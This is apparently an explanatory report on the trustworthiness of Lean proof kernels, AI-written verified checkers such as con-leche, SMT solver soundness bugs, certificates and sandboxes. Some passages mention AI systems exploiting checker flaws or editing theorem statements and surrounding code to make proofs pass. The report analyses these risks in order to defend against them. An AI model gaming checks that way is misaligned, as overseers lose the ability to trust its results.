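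No published experiment appears to have tested whether checkers written by the same AI model make the same mistakes. In one small comparison from the Arena, con-leche rejected both of the invalid proofs that the Vow checker accepted, although Claude wrote both checkers. But con-leche had an expert supervisor and a machine-checked proof, so this is weak evidence about whether two checkers that the same model writes without such help would share mistakes.

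Checkers written by the same model are likely to share mistakes. A current model has probably seen the source code of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean in training, so even a checker written "from scratch" may reproduce parts of them. Without a clear specification, the model also has to interpret Lean's rules in unusual cases, and it may well interpret them the same way each time. Two such checkers would still guard against a mistake made in only one session, but it would be unwise to assume they protect against more. A project that wants an independent opinion should prefer a checker by a different author, in a different language and with a different arithmetic library.

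Patches can also make existing checkers less independent. If one coding agent makes the same change to every kernel, a single misunderstanding of the new rule can put the same flaw in all of them, and they will all accept the same false proofs. It is safer to have different people or models implement the change from a written description, without seeing each other's code, and to compare the results on new tests before any kernel starts accepting proofs it used to reject.

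## Can a checker written by AI be trusted if it is proved correct?

Several checkers can share a mistake, and passing a hundred tests does not show that any of them is sound. A proof about a checker's code can give stronger evidence because it covers every input. Since October 2026, Lean has shipped con-leche, a checker with such a proof. The AI model Claude wrote both the program and the proof, supervised by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO.

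### What con-leche's theorem guarantees

Con-leche reads an exported file containing an environment, Lean's word for all the axioms, definitions, types and theorems that a proof depends on. It accepts the environment, rejects it or gives no verdict. The theorem, as de Moura states it, is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets each type as a set and each definition as a member of a set, so that every theorem in the environment is true. For the motor controller, `Nat` would become the set of natural numbers and `clamp` a function on that set, and none of the function's values could exceed 100.

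Simplified, and with invented names, the theorem has this shape:

```
theorem consistent (S : SetTheory) (env : Environment)
    (h : accepts env = true) : HasModel S env
```

`S` stands for the theorem's assumption that the set theory used for the models is consistent. Given that assumption, con-leche can never accept a proof of False.

1. Suppose con-leche accepted an environment that contained a proof of False.
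2. By the theorem, the environment would have a model, and False would be true in it.
3. False is not true in any model.
4. So con-leche accepts no such environment, unless the set theory is contradictory.

This deals with two kinds of error. If con-leche lacked a check that soundness requires, as the official kernel did in the Collatz case, the theorem would have no valid proof. The same would be true if Lean's rules were contradictory, because a program that followed them faithfully would accept a contradiction. Other checkers do little to catch contradictory rules, since they all implement the same ones. Some people had worried about the rules for nested types in particular. Breitner always thought this worry was exaggerated, and that the bookkeeping in the implementations was more likely to cause trouble than the theory.

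The theorem also restricts which axioms con-leche can accept. An environment with contradictory axioms has no model, so con-leche could not accept Trail of Bits' fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which relied on a false axiom about compiled code.

However, the theorem covers only what con-leche accepts. A program that rejected every file would satisfy the theorem but be useless, so con-leche still needs ordinary tests with valid proofs. In the late November results of the Lean Kernel Arena, con-leche gave no wrong verdicts but declined 9 of the 247 scored tests.

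### What Breitner did and what Claude did

De Moura credits Claude (Fable and Opus) with both the implementation and the proof, under Breitner's "heavy supervision". Breitner's account of the weeks before con-leche gives a better idea of what such supervision involves. On 30 July he explained to Claude a design for a different kind of checker, one that would justify each of its steps in set theory. He had chosen the starting point (a copy of nanoda), the target logic and the statements the checker would have to prove at each step. Claude worked on the code while Breitner revised the approach for a few weeks, until he concluded that it would never be fast enough and abandoned it.

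He still considers that attempt crucial because it produced a tool that rebuilds any of Lean's inductive types, including the troublesome nested ones, from five basic types. The tool also proves that the usual rules for computing with them still hold. Breitner saw that the tool could help anyone trying to verify a checker and announced it on 17 August.

In that project, the human contribution was mostly the mathematical design and the decision to stop. The work on con-leche probably followed a similar pattern. That pattern requires much more human involvement than telling an agent to write a sound checker and leaving it alone. Breitner has also worked on Lean for years, so con-leche does not show that someone without his knowledge could get the same result.

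Nobody has to read Claude's proof to rely on it, because Lean checks every step. A person does have to read a few other things:

- the theorem's statement
- the definitions behind it, especially those of acceptance and of a model
- the axioms and assumptions that the proof uses
- any code outside the theorem, such as code that reads the file or reports the verdict

Serious mistakes are most likely to be in the definitions. If `HasModel` required only some of the theorems to be true, con-leche could accept False even though the proof was valid. Con-leche follows a model of Lean's logic that Mario Carneiro had already worked out, so experts can compare its definitions with his model. This makes them easier to check than definitions an AI had invented, such as those in Axiom's library of finite groups.

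### Con-ron and the faults below the source code

Con-leche's proof is about its Lean source code. The computer runs machine code that Lean's compiler produced from that source, and this machine code relies on Lean's runtime. A fault in the compiler or the runtime could make a correct program give a wrong answer.

To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then connected con-ron to con-leche's proof with Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean.

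1. Aeneas translates the Rust program into mathematical functions.
2. A proof in Lean shows that these functions follow con-leche's checking algorithm.
3. So if con-ron accepts an environment, con-leche's algorithm would accept it too, and the environment has a model.

Rust makes the first step practical because its rules restrict which parts of a program may change a piece of memory. As Ho and Protzenko (2022) explain in *Aeneas*, the person writing the proof can therefore skip most reasoning about memory. The method does not work for programs that use unsafe code, where Rust suspends some of its checks, or that change data through shared references. Programmers often use both for speed, but con-ron's author had to avoid them in the verified code.

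| Possible fault | Does con-leche's proof exclude it? | Does running con-ron as well help? |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm lacks a necessary check | Yes | No need |
| Lean's compiler produces faulty machine code | No | Yes, because Rust's compiler builds con-ron |
| Lean's runtime calculates wrongly with large numbers | No | Yes, because con-ron does not use that runtime |
| The theorem does not mean what people think | No | No, because con-ron relies on the same theorem |
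| The set theory is contradictory | No | No |
| Lean's kernel wrongly accepted the proof | No | No, because Lean also checked con-ron's proof |

The second and third rows are the reason for having both programs. De Moura argues that with con-leche's algorithm proved correct, any remaining soundness bug is most likely in Lean's compiler or runtime, and that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in Rust's. This seems right for accidental bugs. An attacker would need to find a fault in each and write a single proof that exploits both, which is much harder than finding one missing check.

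Con-ron also requires trust in Aeneas, which translates its Rust code for the proof. If Aeneas mistranslated part of that code, the proof would describe a slightly different program from the one that runs. But this would matter only if the mistake also made con-ron accept something it should reject.

The proofs have not made either program slow. In October, con-leche executed 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel when checking Mathlib. By late November, the Arena's calculated processor times were 33.7 minutes for the official kernel, 17.0 for con-leche and 9.55 for con-ron. Most of a correctness proof adds no running time, because the computer executes only the program.

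### The Riemann hypothesis, checked in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he found the proof with the company's model, Claude. No person could read the proof, and under the standards in Lean's manual it counted as possibly malicious.

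That evening, Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted results from several checkers. The table is from Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

| Checker | Result by 22:05 UTC | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, on the compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 modules | About an hour and a half after compilation ended |
| nanoda | Accepted the whole exported proof | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
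| lean4lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only with a higher step limit | Not given |
| con-leche, latest source code | Accepted all 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36 | Declined | Not given |

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They went through Buzzard's four questions from Xena. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, and dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported file. The remaining questions were whether the code proves that statement and whether the proof is valid.

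For the third question, volunteers wrote a file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two tools, `comparator` and con-leche's own comparison mode, confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. For the fourth, the certificate listed the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by outside contributors. It singled out con-leche and con-ron because their proofs also address the worry that Alpöge's proof might rely on a flaw in Lean's logic.

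The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean would have been strong evidence for the result even without con-leche. But all three had contained soundness bugs earlier in the year, and at that point con-leche and its translation were the only checkers in Lean's distribution with a finished consistency proof.

Claude was involved in nearly all of this work. It helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. Anyone who suspected Claude of deceiving people would want evidence from other sources. The checkers by Bailey, Carneiro and Lean's developers provide it, as do the dozens of people who compiled the library themselves.

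In the last row of the table, the version of con-leche that came with Lean declined the proof because it did not support one of the types, so Sutherland built a newer version from source. The newer version accepts proofs that the older one declined. This is the most dangerous kind of change to an ordinary kernel, but in con-leche somebody had to extend the consistency proof to cover the new case, or the theorem would no longer hold for the program.

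The correctness guarantee holds only for versions whose proof somebody has checked. Sutherland's instructions build the program in about two minutes, but building a program does not necessarily recheck its proofs. A user in a hurry could easily run a new version while relying on an old version's proof.

### Lean4lean, MetaRocq and Candle

Carneiro has been working towards a verified checker for years. His lean4lean follows the official C++ kernel so closely that most of the oddities he found while formalising it were also in the official kernel. He therefore hopes that a proof about lean4lean will be strong evidence that the C++ code is correct. Con-leche's proof cannot replace this evidence, and most Lean users still rely on the C++ kernel.

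The unfinished work has already exposed one soundness bug, since fixed. Carneiro has also found an error in his earlier pen-and-paper proof that any two types of the same expression are equal under Lean's rules. The proof sorted statements about types into numbered levels and needed the result of a substitution to stay at the higher of the two levels involved. In fact the levels add up, so a substitution involving levels 2 and 3 can end at level 5. He now lists the original claim as a conjecture. Lean's consistency does not depend on it, because there are other ways to construct the model, but lean4lean's correctness proof needs it in some form.

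Carneiro is a leading expert on Lean's logic, yet he and his readers missed a mistake in a technical lemma. This is a good reason to have a computer check the theory behind a kernel as well as its code.

The largest gap in his paper was the theory of inductive types, the same area as the Collatz bug. In October de Moura expected the whole verification to be finished within a few months. According to Breitner, rumours were circulating by December that AI had completed the missing theory, although nobody had published it.

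MetaRocq, a similar project, formalises Rocq's logic in Rocq itself and includes a verified checker. According to Carneiro, the project also uncovered a bug in Rocq related to removing variables that an expression does not use. MetaRocq's soundness proof assumes that every computation in the logic eventually stops, which Rocq cannot prove about itself. Carneiro cannot assume this for Lean, because some valid Lean expressions send the checker into an endless computation. lean4lean therefore stops after a fixed number of nested steps. This limit can cause it to reject a valid proof but not to accept an invalid one.

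Candle is a verified version of HOL Light. Its developers proved it correct in HOL4, a different proof assistant, and compiled it with CakeML, a compiler that has also been proved correct. Their theorem therefore covers the machine code that runs, whereas con-leche's covers only the source code. This was more manageable because HOL Light's logic is far simpler than Lean's. Ramana Kumar, who published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, helped develop Candle.

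### Is the argument circular?

Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. If that kernel has a soundness bug, the proof might rely on it, and con-leche might be unsound. This worry is reasonable because an AI system wrote the proof, and training can teach such systems to exploit flaws in a checker.

But the official kernel does not have to be perfect for con-leche's proof to be valid. The developers of seL4, the verified operating system kernel, state the requirement in *What the Proofs Assume*, where they assume that their prover "checks this particular proof correctly". A bug in Lean's kernel matters here only if con-leche's proof triggers it.

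Other programs can check con-leche's consistency proof. The Arena includes a 669-megabyte test called "con-leche", which is probably that proof in exported form. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all accept it. A bogus proof would have had to pass all three, and nanoda shares no code with the other two. Con-leche also accepts the file, but that is very weak evidence, because an unsound checker could accept a false proof about itself.

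The proof also becomes more trustworthy with time. The official kernel can check the Arena's file in less than four minutes of calculated processor time. Whenever the developers fix a soundness bug, they can run con-leche's proof through the repaired kernel. If it still passes, the proof did not depend on that bug.

If the proof turned out to be wrong, con-leche would be an unverified checker, much as nanoda is now. To get a false theorem past both con-leche and the official kernel, an attacker would still need a flaw in con-leche's code and a proof that exploited flaws in both. The circularity weakens the guarantee, but a user who runs con-leche alongside the other kernels is no worse off than before.

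Checking the theorem in a different proof assistant, as Candle's developers did with HOL4, would be better still because it would remove the dependence on Lean's own logic and kernels. Nobody appears to have done this for con-leche, and translating such a proof out of Lean would be a large job.

### What Gödel's theorem leaves

More checkers cannot help with the other part of the objection. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved his second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system with ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Carneiro notes that Lean therefore cannot prove anything that implies "the unconditional soundness of Lean".

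Con-leche's theorem gets around the limit by assuming that a set theory is consistent. A version of the theorem without that assumption, for a checker that accepted everything Lean's rules allow, would amount to Lean proving its own consistency. A reviewer who received such a version should look for a kernel bug or a changed definition.

The assumption is also about as small as it could be. Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the set theory is, so anyone who trusts the logic has already accepted an equivalent assumption. With the proof, the user no longer has to trust the program, which is where all the known soundness bugs in Lean's checkers were.

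A consistent system can still prove false statements. If ordinary set theory is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it remains consistent when we add the axiom "ordinary set theory is inconsistent", even though that axiom is false.

For many useful claims, a proof accepted by Lean guarantees that the claim is true as long as Lean is consistent. If `clamp_le` were false, there would be a specific number `x` for which `clamp x` exceeds 100. Lean could calculate that value and prove that the theorem fails, which would contradict the proof it had accepted and make Lean inconsistent. The same reasoning works for any claim that every number passes a test that a computer can always finish. Many safety requirements have this form, and so does the Riemann hypothesis when suitably restated.

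Consistency isn't enough for a claim that a process always ends. If the Collatz conjecture were false because the sequence from some starting number grew forever, no finite calculation would show it, so a consistent system might still "prove" the conjecture. For such claims, a mathematician has to rely on Bresolin and Mamino's stronger result, which ties what Lean proves about the natural numbers to what the set theory proves.

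### Proving each result instead of the program

Breitner's abandoned design was for what he calls a verifying checker, as opposed to a verified one. Each time it accepted something, it would have produced a proof that this particular answer was right, but the checker itself would have had no general proof of correctness.

The checker contained a small LCF-style kernel for set theory. When it worked out that 3 is a natural number, it also had to prove that the set representing 3 belongs to the set representing `Nat`, and when it simplified `2 + 2` to `4`, it had to prove that both expressions represent the same set. If the main program had lacked a check, it would usually have reached a step it could not justify, and the run would have failed.

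The method required too much computation for Lean proofs. Some of it went into constructing and copying very large set-theoretic expressions, and the rest into recovering type information lost in the translation into sets. To simplify `clamp 500`, for example, a checker replaces `x` with 500 in the function's body. In an ordinary checker, Lean's typing rules already establish that `clamp` is a function and that 500 is a suitable input. The set-theoretic version might have established only that the result belongs to some set, so it had to work out the types again before each such step. Breitner calls this extra work the "certification tax". After a few weeks, the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was still not efficient enough for practical use.

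The two methods suit different programs. A proof kernel is small, changes rarely and checks millions of declarations, so it makes sense to prove it correct once and add no work to each run. A compiler or a large search program may change every day, and an AI system may have written much of it. Proving all of it correct again after each change could be hopeless, but the program may be able to produce a certificate with each answer. A bad patch would then cause failed runs instead of false results. This applies the idea of proof-carrying code to a program's answers, and it still requires a trusted checker for the certificates.

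### Patches that have to carry a proof

A project with a verified checker can require any patch to its core, whoever wrote it, to come with an updated proof of the same theorem. Breitner already works this way on con-leche during the renovation of Lean's kernel.

Requiring a soundness proof would improve on review for the bugs that reviewers find hardest to see, which are missing checks. A reviewer can overlook a missing check, but if the check is necessary for soundness, the proof cannot be completed without it. This is true whether the code's author was careless, malicious or a language model. The number of patches doesn't matter either, because a computer can check a proof in a few minutes.

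An urgent fix that only makes the checker reject more would not have to wait long, because the old theorem already covers everything the new version accepts and the proof is almost immediate. Only patches that make the checker accept something new need long proofs.

If a checker is proved correct, the weak point becomes the theorem statement. A coding agent that cannot complete the proof might change the statement until it can, as Meituan's model did when it learned to edit everything around its target. Maintainers should keep the statement and the definition of a model in files that ordinary patches may not change, and have a tool check them for changes before every merge.

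`Comparator` does something close to this, but it requires every definition behind the statement to stay the same. A patch to a checker has to change one of those definitions, `accepts`. The tool would have to allow that one exception and keep the rest fixed. It would also need a set of valid proofs that the patched checker must still accept, because otherwise a patch could make `accepts` always return false, and the theorem would then be easy to prove.

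The axioms need the same protection. A single contradictory axiom that the proof can use would make it possible to prove the consistency theorem for any program. A project can refuse any patch that adds to the list of axioms the theorem depends on. It should get that list by running a separate program on the exported proof, because code in the patch might interfere with Lean's own report.

Finally, the program that users run must be the one the theorem describes. As the string bug showed, a function's compiled version can behave differently from its logical definition. A patch could change only the compiled version, the code that prints the verdict, or the build script that decides which source files to compile, without affecting the proof. Maintainers still have to read these changes line by line. Running con-ron alongside con-leche would catch some of what they miss, provided the same patch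 did not alter both.

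## How can SMT solvers and sandboxes be guarded when they are too large to read?

Breitner and Claude could prove con-leche correct because a proof kernel is a fairly small program. SMT solvers are far larger. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, excluding blank lines, comments and tests. Van Doorn estimated about 20,000 lines for Lean's official kernel. Nobody has proved either solver correct, and nobody reads a whole solver before relying on it.

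### Why a solver has no kernel

An SMT solver normally has no kernel that rechecks its result, so when it returns "unsatisfiable", the user has to trust the search itself.

*A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, by Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, follows Z3 as it works on a small example formula. The formula requires two numbers, x and y, to both be below zero, and either x + y > 0 or x · y < 0 to hold.

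1. Z3's core treats each comparison as a plain statement that is true or false. The first two have to be true.
2. At least one of the other two has to be true as well, so the core tries x + y > 0.
3. The arithmetic solver reports a conflict, because two negative numbers cannot have a positive sum. The core withdraws its choice.
4. That leaves x · y < 0. The arithmetic solver reports another conflict, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.
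5. The core has nothing left to try and returns "unsatisfiable".

A false conflict at step 3 or 4 would have ruled out a possibility that was still open. Larger formulas involve many more parts of the solver. *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, by Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, describes how Z3 combines solvers for arithmetic, bit-vectors, arrays, datatypes and strings, and uses separate engines for some special kinds of formula. Z3 also rewrites and simplifies the formula before the search starts, and a mistake there can leave it solving a different problem. Version 4.14.2 has 657 command-line settings. Lean's kernel at least has its own folder, but in Z3 a false conflict from almost any of these parts can determine the answer.

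Dafny, F\* and Verus, which verify ordinary programs, inherit these errors. Shah and colleagues give the example of a function that loops through a list of numbers to find an upper bound. The programmer states that, before each pass of the loop, the bound is at least as large as every number seen so far. Verus then sends Z3 a query of about 6,000 lines to check whether this could be true before one pass and false after it. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", Verus accepts the step. None of the three tools checks a certificate for that answer, so if Z3 is wrong, the programmer sees the same success message as for a correct program. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) notes that the trusted computing base of the cryptographic library EverCrypt includes Z3 for this reason.

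### What random testing has found

Researchers test solvers by generating large numbers of formulas and looking for crashes or contradictory answers. Disagreements are often easy to settle, because a solver that returns "satisfiable" can also supply values for the variables, which anyone can check by putting them into the formula.

*Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) uses YinYang, a tool that merges existing formulas into new ones. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes OpFuzz, which swaps operators, for example "less than" for "at most". The Yin-Yang project, which covers both tools, last updated its totals in September 2022. For *Once4All* (2025), Sun, Yang and Zhou had GPT-4 read the documentation of newer solver features and write programs that generate formulas for them.

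| Tests | Solvers | Bugs | Soundness bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| YinYang, four months | Z3 and CVC4 (cvc5's predecessor) | 45 | 29 (64%) |
| OpFuzz, one year | Z3 and CVC4 | 819 | 184 (22%) |
| Yin-Yang project, all tools to 2022 | Z3 | 1,199 | 386 (32%) |
| Yin-Yang project, all tools to 2022 | CVC4 and cvc5 | 465 | 77 (17%) |
| Once4All | Z3 and cvc5 | 45 | 4 (9%) |

Each tool searched for bugs in different places, so the falling share of soundness bugs does not show that solvers have become safer. Researchers also tend to count a wrong "satisfiable" as a soundness bug, although in a program verifier it usually only causes a proof to fail. Even so, the project's 386 soundness bugs in Z3 are about seven times as many as the entries in Rocq's list of critical bugs, which covers 20 years.

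Most of the bugs that Once4All found were only in development versions of the solvers, so recent changes had probably introduced them, although three bugs in Z3 had lasted for more than six years. One developer replied to a report, "This was a new bug that I introduced in my last patch". Testing is therefore a good way to check new patches, but it takes a lot of formulas. Once4All generated about ten million, and 727 of them triggered a bug. Z3's developers tested their new divisibility rule in July on 350 random formulas, which is a small number even though formulas aimed at one rule should find its errors faster.

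Random testing also leaves much of a solver's code untested. After 24 hours, Sun and colleagues' tool and its competitors had in most cases run less than half of the code in either solver, partly because the tests used default settings, which switch many features off. A user who switches one on may run code that these tests never reached.

### A misplaced check in cvc5

An instructive recent bug was in cvc5's support for finite fields, number systems in which arithmetic wraps around at a prime number. Zero-knowledge programs depend on these fields to let someone prove a fact, such as being old enough to buy alcohol, without revealing the private data behind it. Some blockchains use these programs to protect hundreds of millions of dollars.

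TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a flaw its team found while testing NAVe, a verifier for zero-knowledge programs. One of cvc5's solvers looks for sums in the form of a binary number, such as a + 2b. If a and b are bits (0 or 1), the sum is at most 3, so a + 2b = 4 is a contradiction. But cvc5 reported the contradiction before checking that a and b were bits. In a large finite field they can have other values, and a = 0, b = 2 solves the equation.

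A single false contradiction like this could make cvc5 return "unsatisfiable" for a whole program's equations. A verifier would then report a faulty program as safe. The right check was already in the code a few lines down, where it guarded a different step. TBTL's fix moved six lines to put the check first. Alex Ozdemir, one of this solver's original authors, reviewed the change, and the cvc5 project merged it on 27 February 2026.

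A reviewer had a fair chance of noticing this bug because the missing condition was nearby. Random testing might have missed it. For features that only one solver supports, Sun and colleagues compare different versions of that solver, so a flaw present since the feature was introduced would appear in every version and could go unnoticed. Comparing cvc5's two finite-field solvers with each other would have been a better test.

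### A certificate for four clauses

Solvers can avoid much of this risk by giving evidence for "unsatisfiable" too. Philipp explains how with four clauses, each of which has to be true:

1. x or y
2. x or not-y
3. not-x or y
4. not-x or not-y

No choice of x and y makes all four true. The solver can record its reasoning as a certificate with two further lines:

```
5: x        from 1, 2
6: (empty)  from 5, 3, 4
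```

To check line 5, a program assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. To check line 6, the program starts from the result of line 5, that x is true. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. Line 6, the empty clause, therefore follows. An empty clause cannot be true, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

The checker never has to search, because each line of the certificate lists the clauses to use, in order. A buggy solver can still produce a correct certificate, and the checker rejects incorrect ones.

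These named clauses, called hints, are the main difference between two certificate formats for SAT solvers, which handle only true-or-false variables. Heule (2016), in *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker*, wanted DRAT to be easy for solvers to write. A DRAT certificate lists the clauses that the solver adds and deletes, but the checker has to work out why each addition is justified. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT, which includes the hints. A fast, unverified program converts DRAT to LRAT, and a small verified checker checks the result. An error in the conversion can't make the checker accept a wrong answer about the formula. The checker either rejects the LRAT certificate or, sometimes, accepts one that is valid even though the DRAT original was not.

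Verified checkers can also be fast. Philipp's LRAT checker, which AI agents wrote and proved correct with Verus, was as fast as the unverified lrat-trim on one processor thread. With eight threads, it took 38 percent of lrat-trim's time.

### Certificates for SMT solvers

An SMT certificate also has to justify facts about numbers, arrays and functions. Suppose a formula states that a = b, p(a) is true and p(b) is false. This is a contradiction because equal inputs give equal results, so the certificate has to include that step in a form the checker can verify. Z3's *Topics in SMT*, a set of lecture slides, points out that such facts can instead enter a certificate as trusted assumptions. A checker that accepted those assumptions would have accepted cvc5's false claim about a + 2b = 4.

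Alethe is a widely used format for SMT certificates. Each step names the rule it uses and the earlier steps it depends on, and the last step derives the empty clause. *Alethe* (2021) reports that getting cvc5 to produce enough detail took several months, during a complete redesign of how the solver handled proofs. According to a message quoted in *Architecture problem* (Paulson, 2025), cvc5 still produced Alethe certificates in October 2025 only if the user switched on an experimental option.

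Carcara checks Alethe certificates. It is also an elaborator, meaning it can expand coarse steps into finer ones (Andreotti and Barbosa, *Carcara*). Slides on the Topos Institute's site (2023) put it at 12,000 lines of Rust, a small fraction of cvc5's size. However, *PICID* (2025) notes that nobody has formally verified Carcara. For a stronger guarantee, a user can have the proof assistant Isabelle rebuild an Alethe certificate as an Isabelle proof.

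Lean users can do something similar with the tool from *Lean-SMT* (2025), which runs cvc5 and turns its certificate into an ordinary Lean proof. On most test problems, it took less than ten times as long as Ethos, a C++ checker, to check a proof. Lean's `bv_decide` command proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers by checking a SAT solver's LRAT certificate. According to *count-catcher* (2026), another tool can use Lean's LRAT checker on certificates of many gigabytes.

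These methods take the solver out of the trusted computing base, but what remains in it varies by method. Philipp points out that `bv_decide` relies partly on Lean's compiler. It therefore shares a weakness with `native_decide`, the feature used in the fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### What certificates cost and what they leave out

Shah and colleagues measured how many queries from real verification projects each solver could finish in 60 seconds. They also tested their own solver, Sundance, which has 13,612 lines of Rust and uses an existing SAT solver.

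| Source of queries | Z3 without certificates | Z3 with | cvc5 with | Sundance with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verus (4,086) | 99.8% | 97.7% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Dafny (11,674) | 98.0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 73.7% |
| F\* (3,195) | 97.8% | 97.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |

The comparison between solvers favours Z3, because every query came from a project whose developers had already verified it with Z3. The first two columns are more informative. Producing certificates made almost no difference for F\*, but for Dafny, Z3 failed to finish about 3,700 queries that it could answer without them. Developers who required certificates would have to wait longer or rewrite many proofs, which helps to explain why program verifiers don't request them.

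Sundance writes certificates in eDRAT, which extends DRAT to SMT. *Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024) found that cvc5 needed much less extra work to produce eDRAT certificates than to produce certificates in its other formats. Shah and colleagues checked every "unsatisfiable" answer that Sundance gave in their tests, and all but one check finished. But their checker can pass facts about arithmetic and other theories to another SMT solver. When it does, the second solver provides a useful extra check, but part of the result again depends on trusting a large solver.

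Philipp avoided this by having AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, extend Z3 to write more detailed certificates. The agents also wrote two checkers for them and proved both correct, one in Isabelle and one in Verus. A person reviewed the specifications, but no person reviewed the code or the proofs. All 3,726 SMT queries from 20 Rust packages passed, 3,710 of them in both checkers and the other 16 in a separate chain for binary arithmetic.

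Checking took 1,345 seconds in total, against 1,405 seconds for Verus's original run, but one slow package accounts for most of the original run. For the other 19, checking took about five times as long as the original verification. These figures come from a busy laptop and include checking part of Verus's translation. They suggest that checking certificates is fast enough for a final release but inconveniently slow while somebody is editing code. The format was built for these 20 packages, so other code may well need steps that it does not cover.

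Several parts of today's solvers still produce no usable certificate:

- Z3's own format doesn't cover all its theories and features, and Alethe covers fewer theories than cvc5's main format.
- eDRAT cannot record the simplifications that many solvers make before the search.
- Philipp's SMT checkers do not handle strings or arrays as built-in theories. Where Z3 cannot justify a step, it writes a "hole", and a certificate that depends on a hole fails.

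Janota and Olšák had similar trouble with their AI-written solver. Certificates were the hardest part for the coding agent, which needed a lot of human guidance and still failed on some problems. It often fixed its invalid proofs but had difficulty including everything the solver had worked out in the certificate.

### Valid certificates and wrong results

Certificates help only if the checker works. In Philipp's tests, three proof checkers accepted "proofs" that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable. One didn't check that the hints for the last step led to a contradiction. Another misread numbers written with a leading zero. These programs are small enough for a person to read, but they still contained mistakes.

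Philipp also found a valid certificate for the wrong problem. SMT files can add assumptions and later remove them. Sundance ignored a removal, found a contradiction that depended on the removed assumption, and produced a correct proof about a formula that still included it. A checker should therefore read the original file itself and compare it with the certificate, rather than rely on the solver's version of the problem.

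The translation from program to formula can fail in the same way. Philipp knows of three flaws in Verus's front end that let a false claim pass verification even though Z3 answers the resulting query correctly. No certificate from Z3 can reveal these flaws, because Z3 has proved the wrong theorem. Patches to Verus's translation therefore need as much care as patches to a checker.

Philipp also planted defects to test which safeguards would stop them. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The ordinary scripts that protected specifications and checked proofs for shortcuts missed several defects until the agents repaired the scripts. A project that relies on certificates should protect the scripts around its checker as strongly as the checker itself.

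### Sandboxes have to be right in advance

Users can check a certificate for a solver's answer before they act on it. A sandbox, however, has to confine a program the whole time it runs. A log of the program's actions would reveal a forbidden one only after the program had carried it out. Users therefore need assurance that the sandbox will work before the program starts.

seL4, the verified operating system kernel, offers the strongest assurance. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof, checked in Isabelle, that its roughly 8,700 lines of C behave as a formal specification requires. Later proofs showed that, with suitable settings, programs cannot read or change each other's data without permission. The proofs assume that the hardware works and that the start-up code is correct, and they do not rule out leaks through timing. When a patch changes verified code, somebody has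 to repair the proof, so the proof catches many mistakes that a reviewer might miss.

Most sandboxes are too large, or change too quickly, for anyone to have proved the whole program correct. Google's gVisor puts its own version of much of Linux between the confined program and the real operating system. Amazon's Firecracker runs each program in a minimal virtual machine. Wasmtime translates WebAssembly programs into machine code that should stay within its own memory. Its developers rely on code review, Rust's memory safety and continuous random testing, which includes comparing Wasmtime's results with those of other WebAssembly runtimes.

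These methods can still miss a serious flaw. In March 2023 Wasmtime's developers disclosed that its compiler had miscalculated some memory addresses on Intel and AMD processors, which could have let a confined program read or change memory outside its limits. Rust's checks did not help because the mistake was in the machine code that Wasmtime generated, not in how Wasmtime used its own memory. The developers fixed the mistake in new releases.

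Wasmtime compiles a program to machine code before running it, so a separate checker can inspect that code for accesses outside the permitted memory. Evan Johnson and colleagues built such a checker, VeriWasm, in 2021 for an earlier WebAssembly compiler. The idea is close to Appel and colleagues' proof-carrying code. Such a checker would catch a bad patch to the compiler, but not one to the functions through which the confined program asks for files or network connections.

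### The sandbox inside a proof check

Proof checkers sometimes need sandboxes. Comparator builds untrusted Lean files in a sandbox because code in those files could otherwise change the theorem that Comparator is supposed to check. Its sandboxing tool, landrun, uses Landlock, the Linux feature that Jia Tan's typo disabled in xz.

Landlock could limit which files a program opened but could not stop it from connecting to a Unix socket with a file name. Programs on the same computer use these sockets to exchange messages, so a confined program might have used one to get a less restricted program to act for it. This is almost certainly the weakness that Linux 7.1 should fix according to Comparator's documentation, because the command that Lean's developers recommend in the meantime blocks Unix sockets altogether.

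The public review of the fix took months. In January, Noack (2026), in *[PATCH v2 2/5] landlock*, proposed three new permissions, one for each type of socket. By late March, Noack (2026), in *[PATCH v7 00/11] landlock*, had posted the seventh version, which had a single permission for all three types. Reviewers were still commenting on the eighth version on 2 April. A week later, Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*, asked for the change to go into Linux 7.1.

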